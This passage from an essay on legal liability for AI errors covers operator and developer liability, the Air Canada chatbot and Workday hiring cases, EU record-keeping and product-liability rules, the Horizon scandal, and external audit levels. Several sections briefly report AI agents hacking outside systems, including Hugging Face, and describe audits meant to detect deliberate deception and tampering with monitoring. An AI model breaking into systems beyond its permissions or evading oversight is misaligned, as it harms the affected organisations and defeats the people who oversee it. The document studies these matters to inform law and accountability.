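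For this to work, a court must at least be able to establish that she checked, and it may also need to know what she found. Suppose it can establish only that she checked, and d is 4. If she discovers a hallucination and operates anyway, she faces a 30% chance of losing 4, an expected loss of 1.2, but earns 4 from the operation. So she operates, and the developer pays for any harm. The check protects her from liability without making the patient safer. She will keep checking for that protection until the accuracy reaches about 0.95, although a check she acts on stops being worth its cost at 0.89.

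If the court can see the result of the check, the user can't shift liability after finding a hallucination, so she chooses the safe option. She also chooses it if she has enough reputation at stake, even if the court can't see the result. She still checks somewhat more often than she should. When the technology is good enough that she no longer checks, the developer isn't liable and has no reason to invest, so ordinary developer liability works better.

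When liability can be conditional, making the operator liable unconditionally is best in only a few cases. Checking has to be worthwhile, the technology can be neither too poor nor too good, the operator must have little reputation at stake, and courts must be unable to see what the check found. De Chiara and colleagues think these conditions may not be hard to meet in practice. The last is met, for example, if a physician at our insurer approves refusals by clicking a button, because a court can't tell from the click what she concluded.

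### Duties that a company keeps

When deciding whether the operator or the developer is liable, courts usually ask whether an existing duty covers the defendant. Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that a party remains responsible even if it hires someone else to do the work. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in their jobs, even if the employer was careful. Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI system because the system isn't an employee, and the law doesn't treat it as a person who can commit a wrong.

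Air Canada tried to take advantage of something like this gap in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, relying on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot, and Air Canada refused a refund. According to a passage of the decision quoted in *Re* (Low, 2024), a post to a mailing list for legal scholars, the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as just part of the airline's website.

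The lawyer Kirsten Thompson (2024) explains in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal found Air Canada owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline was therefore liable for negligence, not simply because it owned the chatbot, and the damages were $650.88. The case would also be an easy one for the model, because Air Canada could easily compare the chatbot's answers with its own fare rules, so making the operator liable encourages a check that works. Hedley (2024) cautions in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that this is a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, so other courts may give it little weight.

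Some US states have ruled out the same defence by statute. In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was more at fault, so the developer and the operator can still blame each other. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

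### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

In the most important US case on that dispute, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday for discrimination. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. He received one rejection less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. Workday argued that the federal anti-discrimination statutes cover employers, and that it only sells software.

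But those statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged such delegation. The court saw no difference in this respect between delegating the work to people and delegating it to software. It also repeated that employers can't escape liability by delegating their hiring, as with a non-delegable duty.

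The judge asked Workday to consider a vendor that sells employers a tool it knows rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell them. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. The court observed that if the vendor weren't liable either, it seemed that nobody would be. This is an extreme version of the hidden information in De Chiara and colleagues' model. The employers can't correct a fault they don't know about, and only liability gives the vendor a reason to correct it.

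The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims against the company. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed that request on November 10, 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

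Workday's filings show how much a plaintiff must still prove once the vendor is a possible defendant. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It says the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. These are one side's arguments, but if the judge breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually and the probability of enforcement would fall, regardless of the law on agents.

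If the agency theory succeeds, applicants will be able to sue the vendor as well as the employer. De Chiara and colleagues briefly consider shared liability and find that it brings part of the benefit of each rule. Giving the operator a larger share encourages checking, but it reduces the developer's incentive to invest by as much as it reduces the developer's damages. The best split depends on whether checking or investment matters more. An employer can check how many older applicants a hiring tool rejects, but it can't easily find out why.

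### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can also try to settle by contract who pays. A developer may promise an indemnity, agreeing to cover its customer's liability. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers who face copyright claims over material its AI generates. Such a promise may persuade more customers to use the system, and it gives Microsoft a financial reason to prevent infringement. It therefore works like developer liability, but requires no change in the law.

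More often, contract terms leave the loss with the user. Some developers warn that their models make mistakes and tell users to verify the output. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether users can verify it. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites, and leaving the loss with her gives her a reason to do so. A clerk who receives 500 risk scores a day without explanation can do little to check them, and leaving the loss with the user gives the developer less reason to make them accurate.

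AI agents, which do tasks such as shopping or making payments for a user, have made this a problem for consumers too. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The bank's position is understandable, since it neither built nor chose the agent, but the customer may not discover a mistaken payment until the money has gone. She could require the agent to ask before each payment, which is an easy and effective check but removes some of the benefit of having an agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive won't fill this gap, because although it prevents sellers from using contract terms to avoid liability to injured people, it doesn't cover lost money.

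In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) point out that when an agent operates inside a customer's account, its provider may not bear all the costs. Some fall on the platform or on other users, who have no contract with the provider. The provider may then spend too little on safety, even if its terms with its customers are fair. Zhang and Xu suggest requiring platforms to admit agents that meet verifiable standards, including that others can audit what they do, and letting platforms exclude the rest.

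### The overseer who cannot check

Many organisations respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to approve each decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this person can be blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and years of automated flying had left the pilots poorly prepared for the emergency. Elish argues that accounts of the crash still focused on the pilots' mistakes.

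Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued, from research on how people use algorithms, that overseers generally cannot do what the policies expect. The policies may then do harm by making a flawed algorithm look acceptable. If our insurer's physician must approve 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, while a careful decision takes half an hour. Her signature makes the process look safer and gives a court someone to question, but it will prevent few errors.

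The best reply is that the objection applies much more to the physician than to the insurer. Liability can influence the insurer's decisions about how many files she gets, whether she can overrule the system without trouble, and whether to use the system at all. In the numerical example above, a liable expert with no means of checking ignores the system unless its accuracy exceeds 0.36. Oversight also isn't always nominal, since a reviewer with enough time and the authority to say no may catch many errors. If her reputation depends on catching them, she may check even when the developer would pay for the harm.

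This reply seems right to me about organisations, but it doesn't justify a rule that an organisation can satisfy by naming a person. Green proposes that agencies be required to present evidence that people can oversee an algorithm effectively before relying on them to do so. The insurer could produce such evidence by slipping refusals it knows are wrong into the physician's files and counting how many she stops. If she stops almost none, the insurer has no good argument that her approval should reduce its liability.

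### Proposals in the US Senate

In autumn 2026, several US senators tried to make both developers and users liable for what advanced AI systems do. They were responding to a series of disclosures by AI companies that their models had hacked outside systems, including government websites. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a September 30 hearing at which the Republican senator Josh Hawley promoted a planned bill. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the next day that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced such legislation.

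Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence, because the defendant must have consciously ignored a serious risk. A company that never tested for a danger might be careless without being reckless. The standard could discourage testing, since a company that has found a danger is easier to convict of ignoring it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at the hearing that hacking laws may pose a related problem by requiring proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. He encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

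The model of De Chiara and colleagues gives some support to Ohm on hacking by AI agents. A user who leaves an agent to work for hours has little chance to check each step, so making her liable would prevent few errors, whereas the developer can change how the agent behaves. Users would still need some liability for giving an agent dangerous permissions or an illegal task, which Hawley's split between design and deployment allows.

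Other proposals are broader. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported in September that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. In October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Hawley faces resistance within his own party. President Trump and most of the Republicans at the hearing emphasised competition with China, and Trump preferred safety commitments that AI executives had signed the day before, which he called "morally binding".

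Neither the hacking bill nor a duty of care limited to catastrophes would help a patient whose insurer wrongly refused her treatment. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators' draft would override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, she could even lose the protection of California's rule against blaming the AI.

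## Records and rules of proof

A patient who sues over a refused claim normally has to prove that someone made a mistake, that she suffered harm, and that the mistake caused the harm. Most of the evidence about the mistake is on the insurer's or the developer's computers. The patient carries the burden of proof, so she loses if the judge is still unsure at the end of the trial.

Suppose a claimant must prove three points and has an independent 60% chance of proving each. She then wins about 22% of the time. If the court presumes that the mistake caused the harm, her chance rises to 36%. If the court also presumes the mistake, her chance rises to 60%. Rules of proof can therefore raise the enforcement probability without changing who is liable or how much they owe.

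A patient can rarely win her case with general statistics about the system. The insurer in our example wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year. If it refuses 5,000 in total, any one refusal has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a court that requires a probability above 50% will side with the insurer. If all 5,000 patients sued on that evidence alone, all would lose, including the 1,000 whose claims were wrongly refused.

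Lawmakers can require companies to keep records, require them to hand the records over, and tell courts to presume a fact unless the company disproves it. The EU is adopting all three, though not at the same time or for the same harms.

### What the EU AI Act makes companies record

The AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications or deciding who receives public benefits. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices.

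The developer of a high-risk system must write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its general logic, what it optimises for, where the training data came from, and how accurate it is overall and for particular groups of people. The documentation must also describe the human oversight the system needs, its risk management and cybersecurity, every relevant change over its lifetime, and the plan for monitoring it after sale. It must include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which official assessors must accept under the European Commission's *Article 11*.

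The system must also automatically log events during use. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these logs to cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications and to monitor the system in operation. For certain biometric systems, the article lists minimum contents, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It has no such list for other systems, so a developer has some freedom to decide what a log of benefit decisions contains.

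Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* and *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduce the developer's duties, including how long it must keep these records. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the period for the operator.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and quality-management records | Developer | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
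| Logs under the developer's control | Developer | 6 months |
| Logs under the operator's control | Operator | 6 months |

Companies must keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, but data protection law may require them to delete some sooner. Insurers and banks that follow EU financial rules on internal governance store the logs with the documents those rules already require.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, so an insurer could buy an old design in 2029 without the developer having to document it.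 Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The Act might not cover our insurer's system. Its list of high-risk uses includes health insurers' risk assessment and pricing, and decisions made for public authorities about eligibility for healthcare. A private insurer's decision on an individual claim does not clearly fall under either.

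### One refusal, traced through the records

Suppose the insurer handles claims for a public health scheme, using a system that first went on the market in January 2028. In March 2028 the system recommends refusing the last three weeks of rehabilitation for an 84-year-old stroke patient. A physician approves the refusal, and the patient goes home, falls and breaks a hip.

The Act requires the insurer to tell her that it uses a high-risk AI system to help make such decisions. This addresses a problem in the California case, where some of the insured members failed because they could not show that the disputed algorithm had played any part in their claims.

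The technical documentation and the date of the decision should together show which version of the system handled the patient's claim, what the developer had changed since the previous version, which tests it ran, and who signed the results. The reports might show that the system was right for 95% of patients overall but only 80% of those over 80. The patient would then know that the developer was aware of a weakness affecting people like her, and she could ask what the developer told the insurer.

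A good log would record what the system received and what it recommended. The log in her case might show that the system had the hospital's discharge note but not the physiotherapist's report, and that the physician approved the refusal forty seconds after the recommendation appeared. The omission of the report would be a provable mistake that a court could understand without any knowledge of AI. But because Article 12 doesn't list these details for this kind of system, she depends on the developer having chosen to log them.

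The records won't show why the system recommended refusal. The insurer could ask a language model for reasons, but Caputo warns that a model can produce a plausible rationale that played no part in the decision, or cite evidence that isn't in the file. Caputo suggests checking each citation against the record and testing the stated reasons against the system's behaviour in similar cases. An expert for the patient could do a similar test by running the same version 100 times without the physiotherapist's report and 100 times with it. If the system recommended refusal 95 times without the report and 30 times with it, the omission probably mattered. But this test requires a working copy of the old version, and the ten-year rule applies to documents, not software.

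These records also cannot establish whether she needed the three weeks, because even a perfect log of an unverifiable output shows only how the insurer arrived at it.

The patient can't get the technical documentation just by asking, since the developer keeps it for national authorities. Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can obtain it through the market regulator. To use it in her own lawsuit, she needs a court to order disclosure.

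### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives her a way to get one. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

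The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that sells the system under its own name, builds one for its own use, or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control. An insurer that only buys and uses a system is not considered a manufacturer. The rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, so older systems remain under the 1985 directive.

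A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by keeping them confidential during and after the case. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the defendant would otherwise hand over large volumes of raw logs.

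She must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the court will presume some of these in the situations below. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required |
| The product was defective | The claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
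| The product was defective | The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link, or both | Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely |

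The presumption for obvious malfunctions suits cases like a surgical robot swinging its arm into a wall, but a refused rehabilitation stay looks the same whether or not the system worked. Under the presumption for broken safety rules, the patient could use the AI Act's paperwork as evidence. If it showed that the developer had skipped a required test, she could argue that the court should presume a defect. She would have to show that the requirement was meant to prevent injuries like hers, and no such requirement will apply to systems like this one until December 2027.

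The last row is the most important for AI, and its value depends on what "likely" means. In Germany, a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, so the rule helps claimants a good deal by requiring them to show only that the fact is likely. In Ireland, civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, so the rule adds little unless judges read "likely" as a lower standard.

Disclosure is also limited, because the duty falls on the defendant and covers only evidence at its disposal. If the patient sues the developer, the most useful logs may be on the insurer's servers, and she would need national rules on obtaining evidence from third parties. The logs may also have been deleted before she sues. She has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but companies may be free to delete their logs after six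 months. A developer that has done so can say it has nothing left to disclose, and it is uncertain whether a court would still presume a defect.

The developer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge at the time. Releasing a better version doesn't prove that the old one was defective. But the directive doesn't reduce what the developer owes when a third party, such as the physician who approved the refusal, also contributed to the damage. The developer also remains responsible for defects that arise from its later software updates.

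The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of non-professional data, but not purely financial loss. One of our insurer's patients who pays $8,000 for the refused weeks herself has lost only money, so she has no claim under the directive. A patient who can't afford to pay, goes home and breaks a hip may have a claim, which would include the financial losses that follow from the injury. People wrongly refused credit or a job would usually have no claim either.

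### The directive that the EU withdrew

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help with some of these cases. According to the Council of the European Union, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims. Such claims can be brought against an operator. For example, if a patient proved that the insurer had ignored the developer's instructions, a court could under certain conditions have presumed that this fault influenced the system's output. National law would then have determined whether she could recover lost money.

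The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Debate over AI liability resumed after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. On 22 October, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament. The Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development, the stages at which the break-ins happened.

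Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the July amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, took a similar view of AI agents at a summit in Dublin that month. The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir that Axel Voss, who belongs to Kokalari's political group, was among the members who see gaps in the law.

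A weakness of the centre-right argument is that the AI Act mostly imposes duties on companies and lets authorities fine them. It doesn't compensate anyone who has been harmed, and the July amendments delayed many of its duties. A better reason for waiting is that the revised Product Liability Directive is only now taking effect, and nobody knows how courts will use its presumptions. But lawmakers can't learn much about purely financial losses or claims against operators by waiting, because the directive leaves both to national law.

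### When courts presumed that the computer was right

English courts applied nearly the opposite rule in cases involving Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded repayment and often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting.

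Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical for increasingly complex systems. Courts then applied a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster therefore needed evidence of faults in Horizon to raise a doubt, but Fujitsu held the error records.

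The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £25,000. He had called its helpline many times about the discrepancies. In 2007 the High Court held that the accounts he had signed were binding unless he could show they were wrong. Castleton, who couldn't afford a lawyer, lost and had to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after a jury convicted her of stealing £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly sought more data about Horizon. In all, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office.

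The evidence emerged only when 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued together. The Post Office resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors, but the claimants' expert eventually obtained it. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The judge compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office settled for £57.75m, but legal and funding costs took roughly £46m of it.

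The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, citing the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

A system can be right almost all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court, so the fact that computers usually work is not enough to justify the presumption. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce a monthly account, and Horizon gets one in a thousand wrong by showing a false shortfall. It is 99.9% accurate but creates 144 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 144, half of the people under suspicion are innocent. The court needs to know what share of reported shortfalls are false, which can't be worked out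 from the system's overall accuracy alone. Likewise, when a patient disputes an AI system's refusal, the court needs to know how often refusals are wrong, not how accurate the system is overall.

Reform has been slow. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults and how its owner manages them. If this raised real doubts, that party would have to prove that the system was reliable. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began consulting on changing the presumption in criminal cases. Change is difficult partly because almost every prosecution now involves some computer record, so requiring proof that each one is reliable would bring back the problem that led to the repeal. The ministry suggested that software-generated evidence be treated differently from routine material such as text messages.

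### What a US lawsuit can uncover

In the United States, plaintiffs rely more on discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Federal rules allow requests for any relevant material that isn't legally privileged, as long as the request is proportionate to the case.

Which evidence is relevant depends on which claims survive. In the UnitedHealth case over nH Predict, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. According to the plan documents, clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, but the plaintiffs allege that an algorithm made them instead. The central question is therefore who or what made the decisions, and company records can show that much better than they can show how long a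 particular patient needed to stay in care.

Useful evidence on that question includes instructions to staff, performance targets, internal messages and figures on how often employees departed from the algorithm's projection. Managers can also be made to explain these under oath. The technical documentation that the EU requires would lack much of this, because the developer writes it about the system and may know little about how the insurer treats its staff.

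Discovery could also test the plaintiffs' best-known statistic, their allegation that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Those results are weak evidence about the other 99,800 refusals, because patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. With access to the claim files, an expert could review a random sample of all refusals and estimate how many were wrong.

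Discovery is slow, as the long wait for UnitedHealth's documents shows, and few patients could pay for it on their own. It also can't recover what a company never recorded. If a company loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The EU directive requires no such intent for a court to presume a defect, but there must have been evidence to disclose.

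### Records that nobody tests

A sceptic might say that all these duties will mainly produce paperwork, and there is some evidence for this. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have data retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Some also treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. The IAPP would want a named reviewer with the power to intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

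Caputo describes a similar problem in US government. Agencies write defensively because they expect to be sued. Revising a single number in an air-quality standard took three years and produced a 200-page preamble. Few members of the public could use such a document to find a mistake.

The Horizon case suggests that the records worth having are those people use in their work. Fujitsu's engineers used the log that later helped the subpostmasters to deal with faults, so they had a practical reason to make it accurate and no reason to make it reassuring. A file that a company writes for a regulator may be reassuring but inaccurate, especially if nobody opens it until there is a lawsuit.

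An examiner could test the files at little cost by picking ten refused claims at random and asking the insurer to produce, within a day, the version, input, recommendation and reviewer for each. If the insurer can't do this for 20% of its refused claims, there is about an 89% chance that the sample will include at least one of them. The test would show whether a patient who sued could find out what had happened, but not whether the refusals were right.

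### Deference that an agency has to earn

Caputo's "deference to audit" is meant to give agencies a reason to keep records that stand up to this kind of scrutiny. A court would presume in an agency's favour only if the agency had documentation and an independent audit to support it. English courts gave Horizon a comparable presumption without requiring either.

The record at the centre of the proposal, the "Model and System Dossier", overlaps with the AI Act's technical documentation but focuses more on how the agency uses the system. It would state whether a person reviews every output, only some or none, and whether reviewers ever disagree with the system in practice. It would also name the officials responsible and account for anything a vendor refuses to disclose. The dossier would become part of the official record of a decision, so people challenging the decision could use it against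 the agency. If a vendor claims trade secrecy, the court could let the challenger's experts see the material in confidence. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights.

An agency would also have to update the dossier and give notice when a change to the system materially affects its decisions. For example, if a new version raised the refusal rate for disability benefits from 30% to 36%, applicants would be notified even though the written rules had stayed the same. The agency would set the threshold for a material change in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result later.

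The main risk is that judges come to defer to weak audits, since they would rely on the auditors to judge whether the system works. Caputo acknowledges that internal auditors may share their agency's blind spots, and would add outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. But these bodies would need more technical staff. Without them, the presumption could make a bad system harder to challenge than it is now.

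Choosing a remedy is also difficult when an audited system turns out to be faulty. Cancelling all its decisions could leave millions of people waiting, including many the fault never affected. Caputo thinks courts should often send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force, but may need to cancel the decisions if the system has systematically denied benefits to people who were entitled to them.

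Confining the presumption to what the auditors tested could limit the damage from a weak audit. Suppose they compared the system's decisions on lapsed policies with payment records and found few errors. A court could reasonably presume that the system handles lapsed policies well, but that finding should not give the agency a presumption against a patient who disputes a decision about a rehabilitation stay.

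## What an external audit examines and what it can detect

Auditors may find nothing wrong at our insurer because its system rarely makes mistakes, because they looked in the wrong place, or because they failed to recognise a mistake when they saw one. A court or a patient needs to know how the auditors worked to tell which of these happened.

### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the company normally begin by agreeing the audit's scope in a contract. At the insurer, it might cover the current version of the system, last year's refused claims and the staff who approve refusals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Goyal,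 Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Three people did the work at OpenAI's offices over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what happened before 7 July.

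The auditor also needs a standard to judge against, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own statement that it wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of claims. Brundage and colleagues say no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for frontier AI. They recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can later choose a measure because the system passes it.

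The insurer's auditors next request evidence, which might include claim files, logs, written policies, interviews with staff and a working copy of the system. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to draw an adverse inference, which they say is what auditors do in other fields. The auditors then run their tests, for example by deciding old claims again or tracing a refusal from the hospital's request to the physician's approval.

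The auditors' opinion should state what they examined, what they left out and why, how confident they are, and how they reached their conclusions. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditors keep a record of its objections. After the audit, someone has to check that the company fixed the problems the auditors found, and that the system is still the one they examined.

### Which test finds which failure

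Suppose the insurer has three problems. Its system never receives physiotherapists' reports from one hospital, the system underestimates how long patients over 80 take to recover, and the insurer's physicians approve most refusals in under a minute.

Auditors who decide a sample of claims again from the full medical files could discover the missing reports, because they would see documents the system did not have. Testing the model on past patients with known recovery times could reveal the error about older people, and the auditors could include as many older patients as they needed. But this test would probably not reveal the missing reports, since test files tend to be complete. Approval times and staff interviews would show that the physicians were rushed. The physicians' review is one of the organisation's controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch mistakes.

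A control can fail even when the decision is right. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US listed companies, gives the example of a payment that lacks a required approval but is still legitimate. It therefore tells auditors in *AS 2315* to expect fewer errors than failed controls. Likewise, if physicians rush 60% of refusals, it doesn't follow that 60% are wrong.

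Auditors can also draw their sample from the wrong records. The PCAOB points out that a sample of recorded bills can't include bills that a company left out of its books, so an auditor might start from later payments instead. A sample of refused claims leaves out patients whose doctors expected a refusal and never asked for a longer stay. To find them, auditors would have to start from hospital discharge records.

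Testing one component in isolation can cause what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors. An auditor might test a developer's best-known model while a riskier version runs elsewhere, or test a set-up that differs from the one customers use. Our insurer's auditor could approve the developer's standard system without learning that the insurer had added an instruction to keep stays short.

### Four levels of assurance

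Auditors always take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers, so that readers know how much the auditors took on trust. Each level includes the access auditors have at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
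| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, past incidents and interviews across teams | Careless practice, and test results that the company selected to look good | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety decisions | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
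| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company's own test results were reproducible and that it had followed its release procedure. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately, AAL-2 by the middle of the year, and the higher levels possibly in 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

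Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1m or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for higher levels. Several million a year is at least as much as our insurer would spend on thirty reviewers to decide every claim again. Audits this deep make economic sense mainly when a developer's system serves many customers or a failure could be catastrophic.

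The higher levels mostly protect against dishonesty and omissions. They do little to help auditors judge an unverifiable output.

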